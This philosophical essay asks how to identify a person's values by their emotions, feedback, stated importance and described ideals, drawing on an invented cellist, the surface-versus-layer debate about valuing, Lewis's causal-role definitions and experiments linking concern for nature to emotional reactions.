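# Defining a person's values by their effects: emotion, feedback, stated importance and ideal scenarios

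## The proposal and why preferences and introspection seemed insufficient

A person's values are the things they treat as mattering in a lasting way, such as a friend, a craft, a stretch of coast or a principle. Identifying them can be difficult. Economists usually start from what people choose, while psychologists often ask people to rate how important certain statements are to them. Another approach is to examine the effects of a person's values, including the emotions the person feels, the approval and criticism they give, what they say is important, and what they include when they describe an ideal life.

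These approaches can give very different answers, as an invented case shows. Ines says that the cello is among the most important things in her life. Recitals move her. She praises her daughter for practising, and when a friend asks about her ideal life, she describes one in which she plays every day. But she plays only twice a year. She spends three hours a day reading her phone, yet doing so stirs no particular emotion in her, she doesn't praise anyone for it, she never calls it important, and it isn't part of her ideal life.

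| | Emotion | Feedback | Stated importance | Described ideal | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cello | Recitals move her | Praises her daughter's practice | Among the most important things in her life | Plays every day | Plays twice a year |
| Phone | None to speak of | None | Never calls it important | Absent | Three hours a day |

The proposal is that Ines's values are whatever produces the effects in the first four columns. An effect of valuing something is anything it tends to cause in a person's feelings, speech, thought or conduct. "Feedback" covers approval, criticism, ratings and corrections, and a "described ideal" is the life or world a person describes when asked what would be ideal. By this test, Ines values the cello and does not value the phone. Judging by her choices would lead to the opposite conclusion, because on most evenings she could do either and she picks up the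 phone.

Conduct is also an effect of valuing, so leaving it off the list needs a reason. The obvious reason is that conduct has many other causes. Ines may not play her cello in the evening because she is tired, the cello is in its case and needs tuning, and her phone is already in her hand, but these things have little influence on whether a recital moves her. However, the other four columns have outside causes as well. She may praise her daughter's practice because she loves her daughter, and would have praised football just as warmly.

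Using several effects gives some protection against this. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* attributes to the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson the view that not just any favourable feeling counts as valuing, and that distinct standards for perception, emotion, deliberation, desire and conduct must govern how a person values a thing. Volume I reports the example of parents who love their children and so feel proud when the children achieve something and alarmed when they are in danger. Wentworth (2025), in *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, uses a single effect, measuring how much a person values a thing by the "yumminess", or yearning, they feel on imagining it. One reader objected that they had considered and endorsed helping sick friends as a value, although the thought of buying and delivering groceries for one was mostly annoying. Using four effects works better here, because the same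 reader would presumably call such help important and think well of people who gave it. The proposal as stated still lacks a rule for cases where only some of the effects are present.

### Valuing and its neighbours

Whether a person values something is a separate question from how good it is, since people can value what is worthless or ignore what is precious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* uses the name axiology for the study of which things are good and how good they are. The two questions are easy to confuse because when people call knowledge or justice "values", they often mean that these things are good, as Tappolet and Rossi (2015) observe in *What is value?*. The four-effect proposal isn't meant to show that playing the cello is a good way to spend a life, and no number of facts about Ines's tears and praise would show that.

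Judging a thing good comes closer to valuing it, and some philosophers have equated the two. Michael Smith wrote in 1992 that "valuing is believing valuable". But someone can judge a thing valuable without any emotional or motivational investment in it, as Sigrún Svavarsdóttir illustrates with the Icelandic sagas. *Valuing and Believing Valuable* (Kubala, 2017) quotes her example and attributes the difference to people's limited time and feeling, since there is no limit in principle to how many things they can judge valuable.

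Kubala also argues for the converse, that people can value a thing without believing it valuable. The argument starts from Samuel Scheffler's account, on which valuing something for its own sake has four parts:

- a belief that the thing is good, valuable or worthy
- a susceptibility to various emotions about it, depending on the context
- a disposition to experience those emotions as appropriate
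- a disposition to treat considerations about it as reasons for action

Kubala drops the requirement that a person believe what they value is worthwhile, and keeps the other conditions. In Kubala's example, a man called Rafael thinks professional sport is a waste of time. While living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship, he starts watching matches in pubs, learns about the German players, and is frustrated when Spain scores in the final. He is not ashamed of any of this, yet when asked whether following football is a worthy pursuit, he says no. Rafael may value only the excitement of the tournament, which he might well judge good because it brings people together. Kubala suggests looking at what he does afterwards. If he goes on following matches and caring who wins, then he valued football itself.

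Rafael's case shows why the wording of the question to Ines matters. If asked "Is music a worthy pursuit?", she would be judging music, and could say yes without having any feeling for it. "How much does the cello matter to you?" is a question about her own attitude. Stated importance, one of the four effects, has to mean her answer to the second question. Otherwise the test would treat Rafael's remark as evidence against his valuing football, even though the remark wasn't about his attitude.

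Desiring something is also different from valuing it, since Ines can want a third cup of coffee without valuing coffee. Philosophers who explain valuing through desire therefore add some further condition. *Do you believe in Deep Down?* (Jahn and Beck, 2023) cites two such philosophers, Gilbert Harman and David Lewis. Harman called valuing "a particular kind of desiring" and admitted that he could not say more about which kind. Lewis identified it with desiring to desire, which fits Ines fairly well if she wishes she felt more of an urge to practise. Rossi and colleagues mention other candidates, including caring and various mixtures of desire, belief and care, but reject them all and argue that to value a thing is to have a particular sentiment toward it.

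Finally, preferences only rank options, so a person can prefer one option to another while valuing neither. A comment in the discussion of *Valuism*, an essay on living by one's intrinsic values, gives the example of someone who prefers Cheetos to nachos without valuing eating Cheetos for its own sake. Likewise, Ines may prefer the phone to the cello at ten in the evening without valuing time on the phone for its own sake.

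### Why a definition is wanted

These distinctions are hard to keep clear because people use the word "values" in so many ways. Some use it for the ideals that fill them with awe or excitement. Others mean a complete ranking of possible worlds, or the preferences that someone's choices reveal. It can also refer to experiences a person likes for their own sake, a vision of a perfect world, the final goals that a person's other goals serve, or the story that gives a life its meaning. Still other uses cover whatever a person holds sacred, or what they would want if old traumas had healed. In a company workshop, it tends to mean integrity and compassion, and people would find it odd if someone named sex or spite, though both plainly matter to many people.

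What Ines values depends on the definition. Her values include the cello if they are the ideals that stir her, and the phone if they are what her choices reveal. If they are experiences she likes for their own sake, the answer depends on how her two cello sessions a year go, and those may consist largely of stiff fingers and wrong notes. Two of her friends could agree on every fact about her and still argue about what she values, because one means the life she would design and the other means what moves her from hour to hour. These can differ because a person can sincerely hold an ideal that does very little to motivate them.

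Wentworth finds the vagueness of "values" useful. *The ambiguity of human values is a feature not a bug* (2025) uses the word as a placeholder for something in the mind that is distinct from preferences, morals, goals and emotional affect, and that nobody has yet precisely identified. Whether the word refers to any one thing is still disputed. A placeholder is fine for someone who is still investigating, but it is less help to someone who has to act on Ines's values now, such as by choosing between cello lessons and a better phone for her birthday. The four effects would at least give that person something to look for.

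### What preferences leave out

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) argues that the concept of preference leaves out too much to define values, though it is the obvious alternative because it already has a precise theory. The paper is motivated by AI systems that would learn human values and act on them, but its argument is about people. In the standard theory, a person choosing between A and B prefers A, prefers B, or prefers them equally. Sotala describes a preference as essentially a function that takes the state of the person and the state of the world and outputs a decision. Everything between input and output is a black box. This has been very useful in economics, because researchers can model behaviour without knowing anyone's reasons. But Sotala argues that for defining values, the black box is a worse problem than the well-known finding that people's preferences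 are inconsistent.

Inner conflict is the plainest example. A drug addict may desire the drug and also desire not to desire it, and a function that outputs one decision has no room for the second desire. Sotala also cites a test for young children called "Less Is More". A child sees a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and gets the treats from whichever tray he or she does not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five, although they understand the rule, and so end up with two. Someone who read preferences off the pointing would conclude that these children prefer fewer treats. (The researchers did not report how the children reacted. Sotala presumes, reasonably enough, that they were not happy.)

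Treating a person as a black box also leaves out what they experience. According to work by Kent Berridge that Sotala draws on, wanting and liking have distinct neural processes, and an intervention can suppress either one without affecting the other. Intuitively, something a person both wants and likes should count for more than something they only want. Ines may well want her phone without liking it, but no one could ever tell that from her choices alone.

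Knowing only what people prefer is also of little help when circumstances change. American law once held that a landowner controlled the space above the land to an indefinite height. After aeroplanes made this a practical problem, Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. To judge whether the new rule harmed landowners, someone would need to know why they wanted control of their land, not just that they preferred unlimited height. Those reasons would show that the landowners were losing very little.

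These objections work best against preference as Sotala defines it, by the decisions a person makes, and not all of them count against preference in general. A defender could treat a preference as a ranking in the child's mind and say that the child prefers five treats but fails to act accordingly. That seems right, but it means looking inside the mind, which Sotala's definition treats as a black box. If the pointing does not show what the child prefers, something else must, such as disappointment, complaints, or what the child says when asked. The defender is then relying on effects very like those listed in the proposal.

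Sotala's alternative definition borrows from reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent learns from rewards in an environment it does not fully know. Reward is what the agent receives at a given moment. The value of a state is the reward the agent can expect from then on, given how it will act, so a state with no reward of its own can have high value if it reliably leads to rewarding states. A value function assigns each state its value. A learner also has to recognise which states are alike, and Sotala suggests that human concepts help by grouping situations that are similar with regard to reward. The definition treats human values as concepts that abstract over situations in which a person has received rewards, and that the person has come to value for their own sake. The brain encodes its value function at least partly in affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that comes with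 a concept.

On this view, years of lessons, concerts and praise would have given Ines good feelings about the cello that persist now that the rewards have mostly stopped. Sotala holds that an intrinsic value survives the loss of its original source of reward, while an instrumental one loses its appeal.

The evidence for the role of affect is suggestive. In one study, the feelings that high-school students attached to images of health-related behaviours predicted how much they engaged in those behaviours. Rats that normally dislike intensely salty tastes come to want and like them when short of salt, so affect shifts with the body's needs, as a value function should. These findings show that affect helps to steer behaviour, but not that values reside in affect, and Sotala concedes that the split between wanting and liking is evidence against a complete match. Sotala focuses on liking because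 of an intuition, described as a preliminary conjecture, that the values that truly matter to people involve it. Sotala also acknowledges that the framework does not fully explain inner conflict, or why people act against their higher-order desires. The definition therefore gives a plausible answer about the cello but leaves Ines's two sessions a year largely unexplained.

*Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* (2020) similarly treats preferences as regularities that an observer can find in someone's actions, so they come after decisions. It treats values as the inputs to the process that generates decisions. It tentatively identifies those inputs as valence, roughly how good or bad things feel, and concludes that finding them is now a problem for neuroscience. The four-effect proposal also holds that values come before choices, but it tries to identify them by their effects, which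 anyone who knows Ines can observe without waiting for the neuroscience.

### Why looking inward is not enough

Ines could also examine her own mind and report what she values, but the report might be wrong. Wentworth notes that people sometimes think they value a thing a lot and later realise they value it only a little. Rafael makes the opposite mistake early in the tournament, when he already cares about football but has not noticed. Much research relies on rating scales, and *Values psychological perspectives* (2015) questions whether people answering them can make explicit judgments about what they value at all, and whether they say what they expect the questioner to approve of. Experiments on self-report give both doubts some support.

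The errors may have a deeper cause. According to *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, people can see their own values only indirectly, through the reward signals their brains receive. If so, Ines can't directly observe how much the cello matters to her. She infers it from evidence, much as her daughter does, but has the advantage of feeling her own reactions.

Jahn and Beck discuss a related point that Eric Schwitzgebel has made about belief. Sincerely saying "I believe it" does not settle whether a person believes something, and the person also needs to look at how he or she acts, thinks and feels. The proposal treats values in a similar way. Ines's statement that the cello is important is one thing her values may have produced, like her reaction to a recital, and it has no special authority over the other three effects.

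The test still relies heavily on self-knowledge, however. Stated importance and the described ideal are both self-reports, and other people often learn of an emotion only because the person feeling it mentions it. Suppose Ines has thought of herself as a musician since she was twelve. That self-image could explain what she says is important, the ideal life she describes, and probably some of the praise her daughter gets, even if the cello stopped mattering to her years ago.

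## Values as a pattern of effects or as the state that causes them

Defining values by their effects can mean that Ines's valuing the cello just is the pattern of being moved by recitals, praising practice, calling the cello important and so on, with nothing further behind it. It can also mean that something in her mind produces these responses, and that her friends can identify it by them. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing*, takes valuing to be the pattern and compares it to extraversion. Being an extravert is just a matter of enjoying parties, making friends easily and taking the lead in company. On the second reading, valuing is more like measles, where the rash and fever are signs of a virus that a person can carry before any rash appears.

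Jahn and Beck call these two views the surface account and the layer account. On the surface account, to value something is to have the dispositions characteristic of valuing it, to a sufficient degree. On the layer account, it is to have a mental state that represents the thing as valuable. That state normally causes the dispositions, so they are good evidence of it. But a person could have the state without the dispositions.

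A disposition is a readiness to respond in a certain way when certain conditions arise. Sugar in a dry bowl is soluble, although it dissolves only in water. Similarly, Ines may be disposed to be distraught if somebody smashes her cello, even if nobody ever does. The surface account therefore doesn't reduce her valuing to a record of what she has felt and said so far. Jahn and Beck count dispositions to behave, feel and deliberate in certain ways, and nobody has to have all of them perfectly. A person can fall short by lacking too many of them, lacking a whole kind, or having them only weakly, like someone who rarely takes a partner's needs into account.

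Leaving conduct off the list of effects means something different on each account. On the layer account, it means choosing which evidence to trust, and Ines's two sessions a year may be poor evidence because tiredness and an untuned cello keep her from playing. On the surface account, it changes what valuing is. Jahn and Beck include behaviour in the pattern, and by their standard Ines lacks most of the behavioural dispositions, so a surface theorist could reasonably deny that she values the cello.

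### Barak and Abby

Jahn and Beck's main example is Barak, an invented man whose partner is Abby. At first he works to resolve tensions between them, shares in her ups and downs, and gives weight to her needs in his decisions. Then work drags him down, he loses touch with close friends, and his health gets worse. He starts to forget what Abby needs, her good and bad news affects him less, and he sometimes lacks the strength to work through an argument. When they talk about it, he tells her he still values their partnership. Later he becomes seriously depressed and loses almost all of these earlier dispositions, but he would still sincerely say, if anyone asked, that he values the partnership.

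| Does Barak value the partnership? | Surface account | Layer account |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trouble | Yes, because he has the dispositions | Yes, because the dispositions are evidence of the underlying state |
| During the talks with Abby | Unclear, because he has lost some dispositions and surface theorists can disagree about how many are enough | Very probably, given what he says and the dispositions he still has |
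| In the depression | No, because almost all of the dispositions have gone | Arguably yes, because his sincere statement is evidence that the state remains |

On the layer account, the depressed Barak could still value the partnership, but his word is almost the only evidence that he does. Jahn and Beck point out that many philosophers accept a sincere "I believe it" as sufficient evidence of belief, and a layer theorist can treat Barak's statement the same way. But if people learn what they value partly by noticing their own reactions, Barak, who no longer has those reactions, may just be reporting what he remembers. A man who had stopped loving Abby but not yet admitted it to himself would say the same thing. The two men could be in different states on the layer account, but on the surface account as Jahn and Beck set it out, both have lost the dispositions, so neither values the partnership.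 Some philosophers would reply that Barak still has the dispositions and depression only masks them.

A surface theorist can still take account of what Barak says. In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, Schwitzgebel describes valuing one's marriage as living in a certain way. This includes being disposed to say that one values it, working through tensions ungrudgingly, not seriously considering an affair, and feeling alarmed when one's spouse's attitude seems to have changed. Barak still has the first disposition but has lost most of the others.

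### The same dispute about belief

Philosophers have a parallel argument about belief. Schwitzgebel is a dispositionalist, the equivalent of a surface theorist. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), he says that to believe there is beer in the fridge is just to be disposed to go to the fridge if one wants a beer, to feel surprised if there is none, and to react in the other ways typical of someone who believes it. In *Against dispositionalism* (2017), Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum defend representationalism, the view that a belief is a relation to a mental representation that the mind literally stores.

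The disagreement is sharpest over people whose words and behaviour conflict. Jahn and Beck use the example of a teacher who readily says that boys and girls can be equally good at maths, but consistently overestimates the boys and underestimates the girls. She shows appreciation for the boys' skills naturally but has to force herself to do so for the girls. Schwitzgebel holds that there is no clear answer to whether she believes what she says, because she has some of the dispositions that go with the belief and lacks others. He thinks that once someone has described them all, there is nothing more to find out. He objects that representationalism always requires a yes or no answer, because a given representation is either in the mind or it isn't.

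Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that people can store conflicting beliefs separately. Schwitzgebel argues against representationalism partly by describing a person who sincerely rejects racism but behaves in ways that suggest bias. They answer that this person has an egalitarian belief that guides speech and conscious planning, and a racist belief that guides less deliberate behaviour, such as crossing the street to avoid someone of a different race. The teacher would likewise have two conflicting beliefs about girls and maths. David Lewis's example of his own beliefs also supports this kind of division. He had believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that a railway was parallel to it, and that the railway ran east–west.

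They also argue that dispositions can't cause behaviour on their own. A fragile glass breaks only when something hits it, and a disposition to act likewise needs a mental event to trigger it, such as the activation of a representation. An old card-sorting experiment gives this some support. People told to pile up the spades and clubs were much faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to pile up the non-diamonds and non-hearts, although these are the same cards. The difference seems to come from how people represented the task. But valuing a cello or a marriage may not fit into a short sentence the way a sorting instruction does.

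Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, objects that representationalists commit themselves to too much about how the mind works. One problem he raises is which beliefs the mind stores. Someone who knows there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, and perhaps fewer than 127. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum consider this a question for experiments, since people should generally take longer to judge something they have to infer than something they have stored.

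A similar question arises for values. Ines might value the cello, music, playing well and being a musician, and it is hard to say whether these are four values or one value described four ways. Schwitzgebel thinks it makes no sense to ask exactly how many desires someone has, and he doesn't see valuing as a different kind of thing from desiring. He compares an attitude to the approximate shape of part of a complicated figure, which many descriptions can fit at once. But a layer theorist who thinks each value is a separate state needs to be able to count them, at least in principle.

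Schwitzgebel also draws no sharp line between valuing something, thinking it important and wanting it. He once had a nineteen-year-old neighbour, whom he calls Ethan, who owned an expensive new pickup truck but said he couldn't afford a four-year college. If Ethan lived that way in general, he valued his truck over his education, thought it more important, and wanted it more. The patterns that fit these three descriptions are almost the same but not identical, so someone like Rafael can care about football while sincerely denying that following it is worthwhile.

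Crane and Farkas (2026), in *Lack of Attitude*, criticise both sides. They propose that people who say what someone believes are using a helpful model of that person's unconscious dispositions, not describing a robust, enduring state. "Ines values the cello" could also be a model, a simplification that helps her friends understand her.

### What the concept is for

Jahn and Beck don't choose between the surface and layer accounts. They think the dispute about belief is fundamentally about what people want the concept of belief to do, and that the same will be true of valuing. A psychologist who wants to explain behaviour has a reason to prefer the layer account. Two separately stored beliefs would explain why the teacher's words and conduct conflict, whereas saying that she has mixed dispositions only describes the conflict. But the explanation is riskier, because it fails if she doesn't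 have two such beliefs.

Someone who mainly wants to predict how other people will act has a reason to prefer the surface account. That account also encourages self-examination, because sincere words are not enough, and a man will find it harder to excuse years of neglecting his marriage by saying that deep down he cares. But one person can want the concept to cover both the effects and the state that causes them. If Abby is deciding whether to stay with Barak, she needs to know how he is likely to treat her and whether something remains that could bring back the way he used to treat her. Jahn and Beck leave open the possibility that each account is correct in its own context.

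They also identify a difficulty specific to valuing. With belief, a person can in principle switch between the two accounts to suit the purpose. But which purposes matter depends on what the person values, and the accounts disagree about what that is. Suppose a woman adopts the surface account because she thinks she values thorough self-examination. When she applies it to herself, she discovers that she rarely examines herself and doesn't mind when she fails to. By that account, she doesn't value self-examination, which weakens her reason for adopting the account.

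This is awkward for her but not contradictory, because she can still judge that self-examination is good without valuing it. If she keeps the surface account because of that judgment, she has to admit that she is not much invested in the judgment she is acting on.

### What the underlying state could be

A layer theorist still has to explain which mental state valuing is. Jahn and Beck discuss several candidates, which lead to different conclusions about Barak.

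Gary Watson ties valuing to judging something good. He says a person's values are the principles and ends they would articulate, in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment, as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. Michael Smith ties valuing to believing a thing valuable, which for him means believing that one has a normative reason, one that really counts in favour of acting. The depressed Barak could easily meet either condition, since it takes little energy to go on thinking that a partnership is good. But the cases of the Icelandic sagas and Rafael count against both views, since in each of them either judging or valuing occurs without the other.

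In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (1999) proposes that this state is desiring to desire. This seems to fit Barak well, because a depressed man may badly want to care about his partner again. It fits Rafael less well, since he wants to watch football but shows no sign of wanting to want it. Lewis distinguishes this attitude from values themselves, which he defines as what people would be disposed to value under ideal conditions.

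On Michael Bratman's view, a person values something when they desire it and also have a policy of treating that desire as providing a justifying end when they deliberate. This explains why Ines doesn't value her third cup of coffee. She wants it, but she has no policy of treating that want as a justification. Barak is harder to classify because he might still have the policy but be too exhausted to follow it. If he has lost the desire as well, then on Bratman's view he has stopped valuing the partnership, so the layer account doesn't automatically imply that he still values it.

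None of these candidates has to belong to the layer account. If believing and desiring are themselves sets of dispositions, as Schwitzgebel thinks, then Smith's and Lewis's views become surface accounts. Jahn and Beck show that Scheffler's four conditions can be read as either a layer account or a surface account.

All four candidates identify valuing with one or two states. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen suggested in 2025 that a value may be much more spread out. His essay *Ah Motiva 2* is about how people could specify the effects of a highly capable artificial mind, but its main examples are human, such as friendship. A person notices a friend in the street more readily than a slight acquaintance, which can revive a fading friendship. Some activities go better with the friend, so starting one brings the friend to mind. These habits, memories and skills support one another, and together they make up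 the value. If someone deleted everything the person knew about the friend, a moment of warmth might remain when the two met, but it would probably fade quickly without the rest.

The friendship example is convincing, but Benson-Tilsen makes a stronger claim about blueberries. To value blueberries, a person has to know what they are, which requires handling and seeing them, so he argues that the hands, or something in their place, are part of the value. But something can be necessary for a value without being part of it, as a heartbeat is for valuing blueberries. His more modest claim, that human values are currently made up of many elements, doesn't depend on this example. He allows exceptions even to his broader claim, such as valuing parliamentary government, which he thinks doesn't involve many regions of the mind in the same way.

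If he is right about friendship, valuing a friend falls between the surface and layer accounts. Some elements, such as noticing the friend in a crowd, are dispositions that a surface theorist would count anyway. Others, such as memories, lie beneath the person's responses and help cause them. But these are too many and too scattered to be a single representation, and Jahn and Beck themselves find it implausible that a very large part of a person could be a single representation.

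### Defining a state by its causal role

Lewis worked out a way to define a state without knowing what it is, and applied it to mental states such as pain and belief. *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis, 1972) begins with a detective explaining that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. X was Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda seventeen years ago, Y and Z met last week in a bar in Reading, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and so on. The listeners have never heard these names used this way, but each name gets its meaning from the part it plays in the story. If the listeners then learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, they have to conclude that X is Plum.

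Applied to valuing, the method has three steps:

1. Write the commonplaces about valuing as one long sentence, T[valuing]. It might begin: "A person who values a thing tends to grieve on learning of its loss, to approve of people who look after it, to call it important, and to include it in a description of an ideal life."
2. Replace the word with a variable to get T[x]: "A person who has x towards a thing tends to grieve on learning of its loss", and so on. The sentence no longer mentions valuing.
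3. Define valuing as the one thing that makes the sentence true. In symbols, valuing = ιx T[x], where ι means "the one and only".

The word "thing" is general, so one definition covers cellos, friends and coastlines. Lewis similarly treats belief as one state that relates people to the various things they believe.

Lewis's earlier paper, *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966), gives a simpler example, the combination lock on a bicycle chain. Being unlocked is the state that typically results from setting the combination and typically causes the lock to open when gently pulled. Anyone can know this without looking inside. The lock contains a row of slotted discs, and setting the combination lines up the slots. For this kind of lock, being unlocked is having its slots lined up. By the same reasoning, valuing is whatever fills the role in the long sentence. Bratman's desire and policy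 might fill it, or Benson-Tilsen's web of habits and memories, or some brain state nobody has yet described. Lewis allows that different states could fill the same role in different people.

This is a looser layer account than Jahn and Beck's, because whatever fills the role doesn't have to represent anything as valuable. The state is defined only by its typical effects, so it can occur without them. Lewis's example is a totally paralysed person who has experiences but can't show them. Similarly, Barak could be in the state that makes most people attentive to their partners, even though depression stops it from having that effect on him.

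It might also turn out that nothing fills the role, in which case the word names nothing. This happened with phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), Lewis concludes that the word also names nothing if more than one thing fills the role. To allow for small mistakes, Lewis suggests requiring only that most of the commonplaces be true. If nothing fits perfectly, the word can name whatever comes closest, provided it comes close enough.

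The four-effect proposal therefore depends on the effects having a common source. Suppose one part of the mind makes people cry at recitals and an unconnected part produces what they say about music, much as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suppose that separate beliefs guide speech and less deliberate behaviour. Then no single state would fill the role, and "valuing", on this definition, might not refer to anything. Benson-Tilsen's many elements could still count as a single state if they support each other and produce the effects together.

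### Whether the definition is trivial or circular

Suppose Ines sells her cello and grieves, and a friend says she grieves because she valued it. If valuing is defined as what causes grief at a loss, the friend seems to have said only that the cause of Ines's grief caused her grief.

Lewis would reply that a state has its causal role "accidentally, in virtue of causal laws". Saying that the lock opened because it was unlocked sounds empty, but it refers to the same state as the informative explanation that its slots were in line. In a lock of another design, lining up the slots might do nothing. The friend's explanation could also be false, because the definition only concerns typical effects, and something else may have caused Ines's grief this time. She might have been grieving for her father, who gave her the cello. If the friend is right, Ines should also tend to approve of people who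 look after their cellos, and to mention the cello when she describes an ideal life.

But part of the objection still holds. The general claim that people tend to grieve when they lose what they value is nearly true by definition, so it can't count as a discovery about values. Lewis accepts that the links between mental states and their typical effects are partly a matter of definition.

The objection is more serious for the surface account, because it treats the grief as part of the pattern that makes up valuing, and a pattern doesn't cause its own parts. But a surface theorist who gives up the idea of a mechanism could still use "she valued it" to help explain and predict things about her. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat conscientiousness this way. They allow that knowing someone is conscientious helps to explain why that person has no credit-card debt and to predict a sink free of dirty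 dishes, although they deny that conscientiousness causes these things.

A different objection is that none of the effects depends on one value alone. Ines grieves over a smashed cello only if she believes it is hers. She praises her daughter's practice only if she thinks the noise from upstairs is practice and doesn't value a quiet evening more. The long sentence already assumes this, since "learning of its loss" means coming to believe that the thing is lost. So the definition of valuing has to mention belief. But what people do because of a belief depends on what they value, so the definition of belief has to mention valuing, and the two definitions seem circular.

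*Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable* (Schlosser, 2020) describes this as the problem that philosophers generally think defeats behaviourism, the attempt to define mental states by behavioural dispositions alone. The standard solution for definitions by causal role is to replace all the mental terms with variables at once. The long sentence becomes T[x, y, z], with x for valuing, y for believing and z for grieving, and the three words then name the members of the only trio of states that makes it true. Similarly, when the detective says that X met Z in the billiard room, his listeners learn something about X even though they don't yet know who Z is.

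Schlosser argues that behaviourists can use the same solution if they allow variables for the causal bases of dispositions, meaning whatever gives a person those dispositions. A surface theorist could presumably use it too, but would then be defining valuing partly by what causes the pattern, which is close to accepting the layer account.

Defining the terms together removes the circularity but makes them depend on one another. Lewis accepts that if the commonplaces are badly wrong, none of the terms refers to anything, including "belief" and "grief". This dependence also limits what anyone can learn from a single reaction. If Ines hears that a cello burned in a fire at the repair shop and feels nothing, she may not value her cello, or she may think it's safe at home.

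## Emotion as an effect of valuing

Ines hears about a fire at a repair shop and feels nothing, because she thinks her cello is at home. Then she remembers that she left it at the shop, and she feels afraid. Neither the fire nor her values have changed, but she now judges that the fire threatens something that matters to her. Psychologists call this kind of judgment an appraisal. According to appraisal theories, emotions arise when people judge that an event affects their goals and concerns.

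Conte, Hahnel and Brosch (2023), in *From values to emotions*, draw on a version by the psychologist Richard Lazarus, who divided appraisal into two parts. Primary appraisal is about what the person has at stake:

- how much the event matters to the person's goals, which determines how intense the emotion is
- whether it helps or harms those goals, which determines whether the emotion is pleasant or unpleasant
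- which goals it affects, which separates anger (a threat to oneself) from guilt (a lapse in one's moral standards)

Secondary appraisal is about what the person can do. It covers who deserves blame or credit, whether the person can change the situation, and how they expect it to turn out.

So Ines's attitude to her cello can lead to many different emotions. She is afraid while the fire is burning, relieved if the cello survives, and grief-stricken if it doesn't. If a careless smoker started the fire, she is angry. If the repair was finished months ago and she never bothered to collect the cello, she may feel guilty. Someone looking for a single feeling that marks valuing would miss most of these emotions.

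Emotions also respond to concerns that hardly count as values. A man running for a train may be anxious, then delighted when he catches it, and have forgotten about it by the next station. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, therefore describes valuing as an attitude that grounds emotional and motivational dispositions that are stable across time and circumstances. Valuing also draws people's attention to what they value and anything they think is related to it. On this description, one bad morning at the repair shop would show that Ines values her cello only if she also worried about it on other occasions and noticed cellos in films and shop windows.

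### Measuring values and then emotions

Conte and colleagues point out that researchers had treated the link between values and emotions as well established without testing it much. They ran three experiments on one kind of value, concern for nature. Participants first rated how much four principles, such as protecting the environment and preventing pollution, guided their lives, from −1 (opposed to my principles) to 7 (of supreme importance).

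About six weeks later, 121 students came to a laboratory in Geneva and looked at fifty pictures. Some pictures showed nature, such as a beautiful landscape or a polluted beach, and the rest showed other subjects, such as a city skyline, a dirty room or a padlock on a door. Electrodes on two fingers measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating and so gives a rough measure of emotional arousal. The students also rated each picture from "very relaxing" to "very exciting". The researchers excluded five students because of technical problems, leaving 116.

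That scale was awkward, because a polluted beach is neither relaxing nor exciting in the usual sense. In the second experiment, 211 students rated the same pictures online from 0 (no emotional reaction) to 7 (an extremely intense reaction). The third experiment repeated this with 270 French adults recruited by a market research company to resemble the general population.

If values produce emotions, people who care more about nature should react more strongly to landscapes and polluted beaches, but not to skylines and dirty rooms. The table shows how many standard deviations a person's reaction increased for each standard deviation of extra concern for nature. The first number in each pair is for pictures of nature.

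| Experiment and measure | Pleasant pictures (nature / other) | Unpleasant pictures (nature / other) |
|---|---|---|
| First, skin conductance | 0.07 / −0.01 | No reliable difference |
| First, self-report | No reliable difference | 0.09 / −0.02 |
| Second, self-report | 0.05 / −0.02 | 0.07 / 0.03 |
| Third, self-report | 0.08 / 0.03 | 0.10 / 0.10 |

The prediction held in five of the eight comparisons. The skin conductance result is weaker than it looks, because the 0.07 was reliably different from the figure for other pleasant pictures but not from zero. In the third experiment, people who cared more about nature reacted more strongly to polluted beaches, but also to dirty rooms, so they may care more about many of the things that unpleasant pictures show.

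All the effects are small. In the second experiment, the content of a picture affected ratings far more than the viewer's concern for nature did. Unpleasant nature pictures averaged 4.45 and neutral pictures 0.77, while a standard deviation of extra concern for nature added only about 0.15 points to the ratings of the unpleasant nature pictures. The analysis held people's appraisals constant, so the 0.15 leaves out any effect that works through them.

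This limits what anyone can learn from a single emotion. Nearly everybody dislikes a polluted beach, so a friend who sees Ines wince at one learns very little about whether she values nature. The friend would learn more from a reaction that most people wouldn't have, such as Ines getting upset by a photograph of a cello left out in the rain.

Conte and colleagues also tested whether appraisal links values to emotions. In the second and third experiments, participants said whether each picture showed something important to them, related to their goals or could affect their well-being. They also said whether they were responsible for it or could change it. Judgments of relevance predicted the intensity of emotion fairly well, with an increase of 0.32 standard deviations in the second experiment and 0.45 in the third. The figures for responsibility and control were 0.15 and 0.19.

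Values also seemed to affect emotional reactions partly through relevance. In the second experiment, concern for nature affected reactions to unpleasant pictures more when the pictures showed nature, and relevance accounted for about half of that difference. It did not help explain reactions to pleasant pictures. In the third experiment, relevance accounted for 44% of the corresponding difference for pleasant pictures. It also helped explain the difference for unpleasant ones, but so did responsibility and control, which the researchers had not expected.

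This is only moderate support for the mechanism. Asking whether a picture shows something "important for you" is close to asking about the person's values a second time. The emotion could also influence the appraisal, because someone upset by a polluted beach may conclude that it must be important to them. Conte and colleagues measured values weeks before emotions, which makes it less likely that the pictures shaped the answers about values. But they didn't experimentally change anyone's values or appraisals, and they acknowledge that their evidence is mostly correlational.

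### Emotion without a belief in worth

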